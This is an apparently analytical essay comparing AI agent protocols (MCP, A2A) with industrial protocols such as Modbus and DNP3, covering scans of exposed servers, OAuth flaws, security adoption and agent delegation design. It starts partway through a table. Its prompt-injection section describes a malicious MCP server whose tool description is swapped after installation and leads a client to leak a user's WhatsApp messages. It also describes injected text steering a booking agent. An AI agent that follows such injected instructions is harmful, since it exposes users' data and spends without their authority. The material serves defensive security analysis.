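| The server checks the return address too loosely | 28 |
| The server accepts clients that never registered | 12 |
| PKCE protects only the first of two linked logins | 12 |
| Routing data passed between two linked logins is unprotected | 7 |
| A one-time code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that ties a reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

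(These numbers add up to 335, ten more than the study's total, so at least one of them must be slightly off.)

If a login result goes to an attacker's return address, the attacker may be able to take over the user's access. A "linked login" occurs when an MCP server logs in to another service on the user's behalf, as 81 of the 119 servers did.

Flaws may be less common among other OAuth servers than in this sample. The researchers chose servers with dynamic registration, and the most common flaw is in dynamic registration. They also had to drop the 316 servers behind company controls, which may well be better protected. The 81 servers that failed to enforce PKCE are stronger evidence about OAuth servers in general, because PKCE has been part of MCP's authorization scheme from the start and doesn't depend on how a client registers.

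### Two scans from the summer of 2026

In June, GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* reported 2,305 open servers, or 2,045 after removing duplicates. The search covered only servers launched with one popular Python tool. A single data centre accounted for 258 entries named "news-extractor". Censys had listed 262 services with that name, so the Censys total probably includes the same cluster.

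In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) went further than the others by calling tools with limited test inputs. In four scans in July, Padilla confirmed 640 servers, tested 414 of them and filed 68 vulnerability reports. Of those tested, 380 (91.8 percent) lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some used fixed tokens or keys. In the one scan that measured it, 106 of 464 servers (23 percent) offered tools without requiring credentials. Padilla excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which probably raised the share without OAuth.

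Padilla's count of 687 tools that run system commands without a login also needs checking, because Censys had already counted exactly 687 services with that kind of access in a far larger sample. The match may be a coincidence, but it would be unwise to treat the two figures as independent.

### How reliable are security scanners?

Other researchers have used automated scanners to look for flaws in MCP servers' code and behaviour. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested the scanners in *Rethinking MCP Security*. They collected server code from public repositories and used AI agents to get it running. This gave them 64,611 distinct servers, and they could test more than 37,000 of these in operation. The researchers ran these copies themselves, so the total does not show how many servers are deployed.

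Existing scanners rated 96.89 percent of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real, and the scanners often disagreed with each other. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* reports an even worse result for an AI review of over 19,000 repositories, where only 4.1 percent of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable.

Scanners also miss malicious servers. Researchers built 120 of them for *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120.

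Even with accurate scanners, the totals would depend on what counts as a flaw. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* covers 9,695 servers, of which an audit had flagged 5,832, or 60 percent. TrendAI did not count the 3,573 whose only problem was missing authentication, which reduced the share with security issues to 23 percent. That was reasonable for a review of code, since much of it may only ever run on its user's own computer.

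### Why the counts don't show a trend

| Date | Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Goldberg | 1,862 | Servers found through Shodan, 119 of them checked by hand |
| July 2025 | TrendAI | 492 | Servers with neither authentication nor encryption |
| December 2025 | Cruz | About 1,000 | Servers without authorization at likely addresses |
| April 2026 | Censys | 12,520 | Services that answered without a login |
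| May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | 3,233 | Open servers among 7,973 live ones |
| June 2026 | GuidePoint Security | 2,045 | Open servers of one deployment type |
| July 2026 | Padilla | 106 | Open servers among 464 in one scan |

Differences in method explain the table's varying counts far better than a real change in the number of open servers, which would have had to rise about twelvefold in early 2026 and then collapse. The dates are also approximate. Some of the vulnerabilities that Zhou and colleagues found have catalogue numbers from 2025, so part of their work was probably done well before May 2026.

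TrendAI repeated its scan, and its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports that the number of exposed servers had risen from 492 to 1,467. Saleme (2026), in *May 2026*, describes this as a near-tripling over nine months. But *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, gives the same 1,467 in an account of the second half of 2025, so the rise may have taken less time. This increase is the best sign of growth in these studies, though two scans are weak evidence of a trend.

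Counts can also change quickly from one scan to the next. Padilla confirmed 140 servers on 18 July, 464 on 21 July and 296 on 24 July. By 24 July, 193 of the 464 servers confirmed three days earlier (41.6 percent) were gone. Many of these were probably experiments that developers had started on a cloud platform and then shut down.

Outside researchers also can't easily tell which open servers are a problem, because they usually can't find out what the owner intended. Cruz found some that were open for a legitimate reason, such as letting AI applications read a product's public documentation. Tenable's *MCP Server Unauthenticated Access* (2025), the description of a check in a commercial scanner, classifies an open server as "informational" and advises the owner to make sure the access is expected.

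The public counts overstate the danger by including demonstrations, decoys and duplicates. They also understate it, because none of these scans would find servers on private networks. A company's internal server may have no login and access to far more valuable data than a public demonstration.

### Was the problem late authentication or optional authentication?

About 91 percent of the open services in the Censys data reported the March 2025 revision of MCP, which introduced its authorization scheme, or a later one. Most of these servers therefore ran software written after the scheme existed. MCP's lack of a scheme for its first four months probably does not explain why they were open.

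The few figures for A2A are similar. A2A agents could publish a login requirement from the beginning, but none of the 285 agents that Girnus and colleagues had found by December 2025 required authentication. Many went on and offline daily, which suggests that they were mostly tests. Even so, offering login methods at launch evidently didn't get developers to use them.

Padilla blames MCP's defaults, because a developer who follows the easiest route to a web server gets one without authentication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81094* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes this problem in mcp-router, a program that gives access to several MCP servers through one address. By default, mcp-router accepted connections from any network and didn't require a token. INCIBE lists the flaw as critical. Since release 0.6.3, the program by default accepts connections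 only from the same computer, and if the operator allows connections from other computers, it won't start without a token.

The delay probably did some harm too. Of TrendAI's 1,467 servers, 1,227 used the connection method that MCP had replaced in March 2025, and Girnus and colleagues suspect that developers copied outdated tutorials. According to Zhou and colleagues, the specification changed so fast that many developers seem to have built only enough to make a connection work. No scan recorded when each server was built, so the scans can't show how much of the problem is due to the delay and how much to authentication still being optional.

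Authentication spread despite its late start. In the Fudan sample, 59 percent of servers had some form of it about 14 months after the scheme appeared, whereas none of the Modbus devices in the 2021 internet scans offered TLS. The servers that remain open are harder to fix, because a new revision of MCP or a safer default doesn't protect a server until its owner updates it.

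## How far does the comparison between the two kinds of protocol hold?

The comparison explains well how both kinds of protocol came to lack security, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen to them. Developers can update an MCP server far more easily than a plant can replace a PLC, and the web shows that security can be added late, even to systems already in very wide use. But authentication protects an agent's user less than it protects a plant, because prompt injection can mislead an agent with valid credentials.

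### What carries over

Modbus began with one client on a private cable, and MCP began with an application that started a program on the same computer. Both then moved to networks where strangers could send commands. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) calls protocols "wildly successful" when they far outgrow their original purpose or scale. It warns that design decisions suited to the original use can have undesirable side effects in the new one, and missing authentication is a good example.

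MCP may be leaving its original local setting entirely. Zhou and colleagues point out that Anthropic's recent guidance presents MCP as the way for agents to reach remote services and suggests that applications can often handle local jobs without it. Local use, which justified leaving out authentication, would then be minor. Cruz describes the same problem with individual servers. Many were meant for local use, and when someone puts one on the internet, "the trusted boundary you assumed no longer applies".

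Both kinds of protocol also spread faster than their security developed. The NSA wrote in May 2026 that MCP's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model". Security then stayed optional even after a secure version existed. Among company-run MCP servers whose authentication method researchers could determine, 38.7 percent had none, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*. The Fudan study found a similar share, although the servers counted here are ones that companies offer to outside users, not developers' experiments. Some are probably open on purpose.

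### How quickly agent software changes

A PLC may run for 25 years. GitHub (2026), by contrast, announced support for MCP's July revision five days before the revision was released, and the four main software kits supported it on release day. Because these kits handle the protocol's messages, developers get most of the changes by installing a new version. Plants rarely have this option. Thaler and Aboba note that manufacturers often add new functions only to software for their latest hardware, even when the functions don't require that hardware.

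The July revision of MCP came only 20 months after the protocol's launch and broke compatibility with every earlier version. Large service providers still adopted it within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. The foundation is promoting MCP, but the companies' own announcements support the basic claim.

This is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems, because the revision saved these companies money. It let GitHub stop writing to a database every time a client connected and reading from it on every request. A revision that only added security would offer no such saving, so it would probably spread more slowly.

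Most software also avoided the specification's clean break with earlier versions. The main development kits kept backward compatibility, so developers could usually upgrade without making that break themselves. *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026) explains that a server built with the new TypeScript kit accepts both old and new clients by default.

### Are the old versions disappearing?

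Four months after the release, Tiwari wrote that plenty of clients still used kits from 2025, including working agents tied to a particular version, internal tools that nobody had touched and desktop applications whose users never update. A server that supports only the new revision refuses these clients. Tiwari gives no counts, but plant engineers will recognise the advice to keep supporting old clients until their traffic nearly stops. The guidance for Model Context Protocol is also to keep existing Python projects below version 2 of its kit until they have migrated. This is sensible, but a project without a maintainer will stay on the old version.

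The published figures on old versions are hard to interpret. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 341 clients in August 2025, and only 95 supported the HTTP connection method that MCP had introduced five months earlier. Nearly all the clients could use local servers, so some may not have needed the new method.

Servers seem to have moved faster, but this is weak evidence that their owners update them. Bloomberry (2026) counted 1,412 company-run servers, and Nordic APIs reports that 93 percent of the servers in Bloomberry's data used the new method. By Bloomberry's monthly figures, 987 of the 1,412 had appeared in the six months to February 2026, so most of the 93 percent had probably never used the old method. Most of the exposed servers that TrendAI found, which are more likely to be neglected, still used the old method.

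Censys reported that 89.4 percent of the open services it found in April 2026 were on the March 2025 revision, which two later revisions had already replaced. The software may still have been up to date, because the rules at the time required a server to reply with the version the client requested if it supported that version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Censys thought the March revision was the latest, so its scanner probably requested it, and a fully updated server could have replied with that version too.

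The 1,034 services (8.3 percent) that replied with the original November 2024 version are more informative. If the scanner asked for the March revision, these services probably still couldn't use it more than a year after its release.

None of this settles whether lock-in is weak or just hasn't arrived, but the second seems more likely. Anthropic says monthly downloads of the kits quadrupled in 2026. During such fast growth, new software can hide a growing number of old installations, and their share will become visible only when growth slows. Large users are also asking for stability. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, writes that enterprises "cannot afford silent breakages". The maintainers of Model Context Protocol now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, with an exception that shortens this to ninety days.

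Agent protocols may produce less lock-in than plants do, though, because many public MCP servers exist only briefly, as Padilla's scans showed. The equivalent of an old PLC is more likely to be an internal tool that works, has access to valuable data and has no maintainer. The features deprecated in July 2026 can't be removed before July 2027. Whether the protocol's maintainers then remove them on schedule will be a much better test of lock-in than the release was.

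### How the web moved to HTTPS

The web's move from HTTP to HTTPS is the strongest counterexample to the industrial story. Thaler and Aboba note that HTTP also had no confidentiality at first, and its basic login method sent passwords unencrypted. In 1995, Netscape released a browser with SSL, the predecessor of TLS. HTTPS puts the ordinary HTTP message inside TLS and uses a separate port, the same design the Modbus Organization adopted in 2018, so the technical approach can't explain why HTTPS succeeded while the Modbus retrofit has barely started.

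For two decades, many websites used HTTPS only for logins and payments, if at all. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40 percent in late 2015 to about 80 percent by early 2020.

One reason was that certificates became free and automatic. Website owners had usually had to buy them, install them by hand and remember to renew them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the web server requests a certificate for a domain, and Let's Encrypt gives it a value to publish at a set address on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches the value to confirm that whoever runs the program controls the domain, and issues the certificate. Certificates originally lasted 90 days, and the program renewed them automatically.

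Browser makers pressed website owners to adopt HTTPS. From January 2017, Google's Chrome labelled HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it began labelling all HTTP pages this way. Browsers also reserved some features for HTTPS, including access to the user's location and a faster version of HTTP. Many website owners didn't have to do anything, because their hosting company switched HTTPS on for them.

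It is hard to say how much each change contributed. HTTPS use was already rising in 2015, partly because of the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance. But together the changes reversed the incentives that hold back secure Modbus. A website owner could switch alone, at almost no cost, and benefit immediately, because every visitor's browser already supported HTTPS.

Even this success took about 25 years, and it is weakest on private networks. A public certificate authority can't readily check a name that exists only inside a company or a plant, so the web pages for configuring printers, routers and PLCs often still use plain HTTP.

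### Do agent protocols have the same conditions?

| | HTTPS | Modbus Security | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to present credentials? | The website | The client and the PLC | The client, usually for a user |
| Can one side switch alone? | Yes, browsers already supported it | No | No, the client must support OAuth too |
| Are credentials free and automatic? | Yes, since 2015 | Each plant makes its own arrangements | Client identifiers can be, but user logins take work |
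| Who can press others to switch? | A few browser makers | Mainly the plant's owner | Makers of popular AI applications |

MCP inherits part of the web's solution. A remote server with a public domain can get a free certificate, which proves the server's identity and allows encryption. But HTTPS doesn't normally check who is visiting, so websites have to provide their own logins, which open MCP servers lack.

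A client can now identify itself with a file at a web address, which takes almost no work. The server's owner still needs user accounts and an authorization server, and has to connect them correctly. According to Model Context Protocol, developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Many still get it wrong, as the flaws that the Fudan researchers found in OAuth servers show. Agent protocols don't yet have anything that makes logins as easy to set up as Let's Encrypt made certificates.

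The makers of popular AI applications could have the same role as the browser makers. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, make the assistants that most people use, and a server's owner would want it to work with all of them. Anthropic lists over 950 MCP servers in its Claude directory, and developers must submit their servers to be included. But companies also build their own agents, and many other programs can connect to servers, as the 341 clients in the 2025 study show.

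This kind of pressure also works less directly for MCP. Chrome warned the visitor, who was the person at risk. An open MCP server often puts its owner's data at risk, and an attacker can use a client without warnings or restrictions. If the main AI applications refused to connect to open servers, owners who wanted users would add a login, but owners who had forgotten about their servers wouldn't notice. A public weather service would also have to add a login it doesn't need.

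Public servers run by companies therefore have a good chance of developing as the web did. Internal and abandoned servers are in much the same position as equipment in a plant, because nobody outside can apply pressure.

### Would a more secure protocol have lost?

A protocol that demands too much of its first users may never become popular enough for its security to matter. Thaler and Aboba offer some support for this objection. They conclude from eight case studies that early success depends mainly on meeting a real need and on letting early adopters benefit before everyone else joins. Security made little difference, partly because attackers often ignore protocols that few people use.

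For example, they compare RADIUS and TACACS+, two protocols that network equipment uses to check logins. TACACS+ had better security, but RADIUS was more widely adopted because its code, specification and maintenance were more open. MCP's creators could fairly argue that requiring OAuth in November 2024 would have put off the developers who were trying MCP on their own computers.

But the case studies suggest that difficult setup puts users off, and that security is only one possible cause of the difficulty. Weak security was not the reason RADIUS won. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, succeeded because its security was easy to install. Its rivals required a special key server or keys arranged in advance, while SSH let users accept an unfamiliar computer's key on the first connection. Experts criticised this shortcut, and the first version had a serious flaw, but users got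 far more protection than they'd had before. OPC UA also had security in its first version and became a major industrial standard, though many owners ran it with the security turned off.

Forrester's *MCP Doesn't Stand For "Many Critical Problems"* warns that authentication adds delay and certificate management to agent systems. The delay was a serious problem for DNP3 at 1,200 bits per second. It matters much less for an agent, because a language model often takes seconds to choose its next step. Authentication still takes developers' time, but better development kits and defaults can reduce that.

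Thaler and Aboba also write that a protocol can survive security flaws if later versions can fix them, but that flaws combined with "limited extensibility" tend to be "deadly". Modbus fits this claim poorly, since it had both problems and remains in use after 47 years. Private networks and firewalls kept most attackers away, so the protocol survived with its flaws unfixed. MCP is much easier to extend, because each request includes the protocol version.

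The adoption argument is therefore a reasonable defence of MCP's first version but a poor reason to keep authentication optional everywhere now. The NSA already calls MCP the de facto standard, and developers who need to connect to MCP servers are unlikely to abandon the protocol over a login requirement.

### When the genuine client sends the wrong command

Control software in a plant mostly sends the commands its program or operator specifies. If a PLC can verify that a command came from that software, the command is probably intended, unless an intruder has taken over the control centre. A language model chooses its next tool call based on the user's request, web pages, emails and tool descriptions. Much of this text is written by strangers, so injected text can change the requests a genuine client sends.

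The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval. To avoid suspicion, the server offered a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use. Authenticating both servers wouldn't have prevented this, because the malicious server could have had a valid certificate and the user had chosen to connect to it.

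Removing malicious servers would not be enough either, because an honest mailbox server has to return the emails that strangers send, including any that contain injected instructions. A signature can show which server delivered the text, but not whether the text is safe for a model to read. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, adds that text from one server can influence an agent's later calls to other, uncompromised servers, and cites a 78.3 percent success rate for attacks on an agent with five connected servers. That figure is second-hand and comes without details of the attacks, so it can't show how often agents in ordinary use would be misled.

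Industrial plants have a milder version of this problem, since false measurements can mislead an operator. But measurements are numbers, so software can reject impossible values, such as a tank level of 400 percent. No equally simple check can show whether a paragraph contains an instruction that a model might follow.

Authentication still prevents a great deal of harm. An attacker could have read the customer records that the Fudan researchers found on an open server without using prompt injection. Dhamsania also reports a comparison of the NSA's guidance with a list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Only two of the ten arise in the text that an agent reads, while the other eight include problems with credentials, permissions and identity. Counting categories doesn't show which ones cause the most damage, but it suggests that ordinary access control can still prevent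 many problems.

Authentication also lets a server limit the damage from a misled agent. If the server can identify the client and the user, it can restrict what that client may do for that user. A travel assistant with read-only access to a calendar might still leak the user's appointments after reading a malicious web page, but it couldn't delete them.

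## Which identity and permission features belong in the first version?

The industrial retrofits suggest that a feature belongs in a protocol's first version if adding it later would mean changing both ends of every connection, or if a gateway couldn't supply it because the information was never in the message. Plants can add encryption late because a pair of gateways can encrypt plain Modbus commands between them without involving the PLC. But no gateway can determine which program or operator wrote an unauthenticated command.

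Internet routing shows the same pattern. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the Border Gateway Protocol, in which any network can claim to have a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that can verify such claims.

Developers can add information to MCP and A2A messages without breaking old programs, because the messages consist of labelled fields and software usually skips a label it doesn't recognise. Restrictions are harder to add, because a booking service that skips a field containing a $400 limit could sell a $900 ticket. The first version therefore needs a rule that a receiver must refuse a request if it doesn't understand the limits. Digital certificates already have a similar rule, which requires software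 to reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise an item marked "critical".

Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant to book a flight for up to $400. The assistant hands the job to a travel company's agent, which calls an airline's booking service. The airline has never dealt with Maria's assistant, but it should be able to check that the request is within her limit.

### An identity for the agent

An agent with its own identity has a key or certificate separate from its user's credentials. The airline can then tell Maria from her assistant, and block a misbehaving assistant without locking Maria out of her account. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available technology, the standards community has mostly treated agents as "workloads" (running programs) rather than as users. Each agent gets a certificate or signed token that contains its name.

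What counts as one agent is less obvious. Chan and colleagues propose identifying each instance, meaning a model together with one user's tools and history. If two people use the same assistant, one of them may open a web page that hijacks only their instance.

MCP's authorization scheme identifies the client application and, through the token, the user. It can show that a request came from a certain brand of assistant acting for Maria, but not which of her running agents sent it. An A2A card describes the agent that receives a task, not the caller. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the caller may be a coordinating service acting for an end user.

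DNP3 dropped its user identities because the master held every user's key and could pose as any of them. An AI application that holds its users' tokens can similarly pose as them. A separate agent identity wouldn't stop the application from misusing a token, but the airline would at least see "the assistant, for Maria" instead of just "Maria". Agent identity clearly passes the test, because both ends have to handle the new credential and a gateway can't identify the agent behind a request that names only a user.

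### A record of who delegated to whom

OAuth handles delegation well when Maria approves her assistant. It is less help when the assistant creates sub-agents because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an OAuth token can't link the sub-agents' actions to the agent that created them. *AI Identity* describes a scheme called AIMS, whose credentials tie each agent to the person or organisation that owns it, so that an auditor can trace its actions back to a human.

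MCP's ban on forwarding tokens improves security but makes a separate record more necessary. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must not pass the token it received to another service and must instead get a new one from that service's authorization server. This stops one token from spreading through a chain of companies, but the new token need not mention Maria or her assistant. A client's IP address is lost in the same way at a Modbus gateway. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?*, published by a software vendor, warns users not to assume that A2A passes on a user's permissions.

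*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a remedy based on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that tells a service who the user is. Under the proposal, the receiver checks every link in the delegation chain, and no agent can pass on more permission than it has. Each party must explicitly agree to delegate. A service may also limit the length of the chain, which is useful because every extra agent is another place where prompt injection could occur.

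Tabata argues that MCP needs consistent use of established OAuth practices, not a fundamentally new identity model. That is probably right for an assistant and a file server inside one company. It is less convincing for Maria's booking, where the airline has to judge a permission that passed through two agents it doesn't know. The first version should therefore include a delegation record, which the airline can't reconstruct if the travel company's agent leaves it out.

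### Limits by tool, by writing and by amount

The NSA found that MCP servers with authentication often don't distinguish between permissions to create, read, update and delete data. It also criticises MCP for having no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection begins.

These are real gaps, but many can wait. Each request names the tool it calls, so a server's owner can block the delete tool for certain users without changing any client. Modbus Security's role rules work much the same way. Model Context Protocol also lets a server base the scopes it requires on a request's inputs, so an airline could require an extra scope for expensive tickets. The main drawback of leaving this to each server is that scope names have no shared meaning, and a company with fifty servers may have to write fifty sets of rules.

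Broad permission categories can also be misleading. *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026) proposes minimum trust levels for AI agents that send Modbus commands. An agent needs level 1 to read, level 2 to write one register and level 3 to write several. But one register may control the chlorine dose for a whole town, and the Modbus message doesn't identify what the register controls. The draft also seems inconsistent, because its summary table lists write operations under level 3.

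A limit on the amount is different because Maria sets it, and the airline can't know it unless somebody passes it on. The limit should be a number in a defined field. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They suggest that a language model turn the user's sentence into precise rules, which the user then checks. They acknowledge that users may miss mistakes and that prompt injection could corrupt the translation. Maria could type a simple limit such as $400 directly into the field.

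An agent with several narrowly limited tokens can still hold a dangerous combination of permissions. blytkerchan notes that a DNP3 master with several links to an outstation effectively has the combined rights of all those links. The NSA describes a similar problem with GitHub, where a malicious or compromised tool could read a private project and publish its contents in a public one. An agent that needs only one of those permissions shouldn't have both.

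### Tokens for one server

MCP's rule that each token is for one server dates from June 2025, seven months after the protocol's launch. According to the MCP specification, the protection also depends on whether the authorization server supports it, so the client, the MCP server and the authorization server all have to cooperate. WorkOS found that developers still widely omit their part, as the test would lead you to expect for a feature that was added late. In A2A, whether a token is limited to one server depends on the login method listed on each agent's card.

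DNP3 had a similar weakness. Cremers and colleagues wanted messages that change an update key to name the outstation they were for.

A thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was issued for. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes tying each token to the client's private key, so the token is useless without the key. Both clients and servers would have to change, so this too is better done early. MCP's maintainers plan something similar.

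### Signed messages and replay

TLS is enough when Maria's assistant talks directly to one service. If another program forwards the message, a signature inside the message is useful because the final receiver can still check who wrote it. DNP3's authentication code allows the same check.

A signature alone doesn't stop someone from copying a valid request and sending it again. To prevent this, the sender includes a timestamp and a random value called a nonce, and signs both. If the airline accepts requests for only 60 seconds, it needs to remember the nonces from the last minute and reject any it has already seen. The specification has to require this rejection. DNP3's standard was unclear about repeated sequence numbers, which left room for unsafe products.

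NSA guidance recommends adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection to MCP messages. It also says that MCP doesn't ensure that repeating a request is harmless. If an airline's reply to a booking request gets lost, an honest agent may try again with a new nonce and buy a second ticket. Each booking therefore also needs an order number that stays the same when the agent retries.

MCP's core still has no message signatures, and A2A defines signatures for agent cards but not for tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation says two A2A software kits already include functions to sign and check cards, so developers could build on that code to sign tasks.

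A sensible first version would define a signature format and require signatures only for payments, deletions and requests that pass through intermediaries. Requiring them on everything would be excessive, because managing keys takes work and a weather query doesn't need a signature. The signatures should use private keys that only the sender holds. If an airline shared a key with the sender, it could forge the requests it was supposed to verify.

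### Expiry and revocation

An expiry time limits how long a forgotten or stolen token works, and revocation can disable the token sooner. Under the Model Context Protocol, authorization servers SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens, but the protocol sets no maximum lifetime. The NSA complained that the core specification doesn't require such token management.

If the airline checks only the expiry time, an agent with a one-hour token can keep acting for up to an hour after Maria cancels its permission. Five-minute tokens reduce the delay but require 12 times as many renewals. The airline could instead check a list of cancelled tokens before each booking. Sharif wants revocation to reach every gateway in a plant within one second.

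Plants can lose contact with the outside world for long periods, so fast revocation isn't always possible. Morrison (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, asks each plant to declare how long revocation may take. A gateway must refuse an agent's command if it can't check the agent's authority. Morrison acknowledges that an attacker could therefore block legitimate commands by disrupting the checks. Emergency shutdowns must never depend on these checks. This exception addresses a concern raised by CISA's interviewees, who feared that an expired certificate could block a safety message.

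Much of this can improve after launch. An authorization server can shorten its tokens' lifetimes without any change to clients if they can already renew tokens. Token renewal therefore belongs in the first version, as does an identifier for Maria's original permission that every later message repeats. Without that identifier, she could cancel her assistant's token while the travel company's agent kept using its own.

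### Changing cryptographic methods

Cryptographic algorithms become outdated before installed equipment is replaced, as SHA-1 did in DNP3 and OPC UA. Each signed message should therefore identify the algorithm and key used to sign it, so that receivers can support both the old method and the new one during a transition.

TLS and OAuth give MCP most of its ability to change cryptographic algorithms, and A2A's card signatures name the key. Sharif's draft instead requires one algorithm, ECDSA P-256, which is risky for equipment that may last 25 years because a large enough quantum computer could break it. The draft's sample message has a version number but no field for the algorithm, so changing the algorithm would probably require a new version of the protocol.

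If a protocol supports several algorithms, an attacker may ask for the weakest, so the receiver should decide which ones it accepts and be able to drop old ones. Developers also need to test these controls before relying on them, since Thomson and Pauly found that programs often fail when a previously unused option is used. New algorithms can be added in later versions.

### The $400 booking, message by message

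Suppose the travel company's agent finds a suitable flight for $385. The table shows what each party would have to state for the airline to check Maria's limit.

| | Maria's permission | Assistant's task for the travel company's agent | Agent's request to the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maria | The assistant | The travel company's agent |
| On whose behalf | Her own | Maria's | Maria's, through the assistant |
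| Action | Book one flight to Lisbon | Book one flight to Lisbon | Book a named flight for $385 |
| Limit | $400 in total, including fees | $400 or less | The limits from both earlier steps |
| May the receiver delegate? | Yes, once | No | No |
| Intended receiver | The assistant | The travel company's agent | The airline |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. or earlier | One minute after sending |
| Identifiers | Permission number | Same permission number | Same permission number, order number and nonce |
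| Proof | Maria's signature | The assistant's signature and Maria's permission | The agent's signature and both earlier permissions |

The airline then makes these checks:

1. Maria's signature is genuine, and her permission names the assistant.
2. The assistant's signature shows that it chose the travel company's agent, and Maria allowed that step.
3. The second limit is no higher than the first, and $385 is within both.
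4. Nobody has cancelled the permission, and it hasn't expired.
5. The travel company's agent signed this request for this airline, and the nonce is new.

To make the first check, the airline needs to trust some organisation that vouches for Maria's key, such as her identity provider.

With today's protocols, the assistant would probably write "up to $400" in the text of an A2A task, and the travel company's agent would call the airline with its own token. If prompt injection led that agent to choose a $900 ticket, the airline would see an authorized agent making an ordinary booking.

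Even the full set of checks doesn't limit total spending. The assistant could give two travel agents permission to spend $400 each. Each would be within Maria's limit, but together they could spend $800 at two airlines. The rule that permissions may only shrink doesn't prevent this, so someone has to keep a running total. South and colleagues suggest making purchases through booking services that store the user's card securely and enforce spending limits. Maria could also use a payment card with a $400 limit, which works today without any change to MCP or A2A.

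This is a good argument against putting too much into the protocol. But a card limit restricts only spending. It can't stop an agent from deleting too many files or booking the wrong kind of trip, and it doesn't show the airline who authorized the purchase.

### What must come first and what can wait

| Feature | First version | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | A credential separate from the user's | Public registries and certification of agents |
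| Delegation | A signed chain and a number for the original permission | Better tools for displaying and managing chains |
| Permissions | User-set limits, and a duty to refuse unfamiliar ones | Shared role names and finer rules for tools, reading and writing |
| Tokens | The intended server's name, and preferably a link to the client's key | Central management for companies |
| Signing | A format with a timestamp and nonce, required for risky or forwarded requests | Signatures on routine requests |
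| Expiry and revocation | An expiry time, and clients that can renew tokens | Shorter lifetimes and faster revocation |
| Cryptographic methods | Labels for the algorithm and key | New algorithms |

By this standard, the biggest gaps in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are the delegation chain, user-set limits and message signatures. The July 2026 revision would have been a good time to add them, since it broke compatibility anyway. MCP can still add them as extensions, but its authorization extensions are optional. An optional delegation chain would help the airline only if the assistant and the travel company's agent both used it.

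Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources might focus on tools that work without wide adoption, though they take no position on what to build first. That focus makes sense for a company protecting its own agents, but protocol designers should probably start with features that need everyone's cooperation, because those are the hardest to add once millions of people use the protocol.

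### How the published proposals compare

Although the proposals use different terms, most call for the receiver to know which agent is acting and for whom. They differ in how much they specify.

| Proposal | Main idea | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Link agents to responsible people or companies, and give instances their own IDs | A research agenda, not a message format |
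| South and colleagues | Separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation | Repeated logins, and reliance on identity providers |
| *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | Check the whole delegation chain and shrink permissions at each step | Shrinking permissions doesn't limit total spending |
| Morrison | Refuse an agent's industrial command unless signed proof of its authority comes with it | No format for any particular industrial protocol yet |
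| Sharif | Sign each industrial message, with gateways for old devices | Protection ends at the gateway for old devices |
| Ambekar | Tie tokens to the client's key | Doesn't by itself set a spending limit |

The design by South and colleagues comes closest to what Maria needs. One token identifies her, another describes her agent, and she signs a third that refers to both and states the agent's limits and expiry time. Any service that trusts her identity provider can check all three. Their criticism that MCP lacked broader authentication was fair in January 2025, two months before MCP added an authorization scheme.

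Organisations that write login standards have since become involved in that work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) covers authentication, authorization and security for agents. It was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, and WorkOS supported its completion. The US standards agency NIST also has a project on agent identity and authorization. Neither the paper nor the project is a finished standard for delegation between agents.

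The papers by Morrison, Sharif and Ambekar are individual internet drafts. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force without its endorsement, and a draft expires within six months unless the author updates it. Morrison reports that the proposed design has no interoperable implementations and asks industrial engineers to review it. The drafts offer useful, detailed suggestions, but they are weak evidence that a design works in practice.

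### The privacy objection

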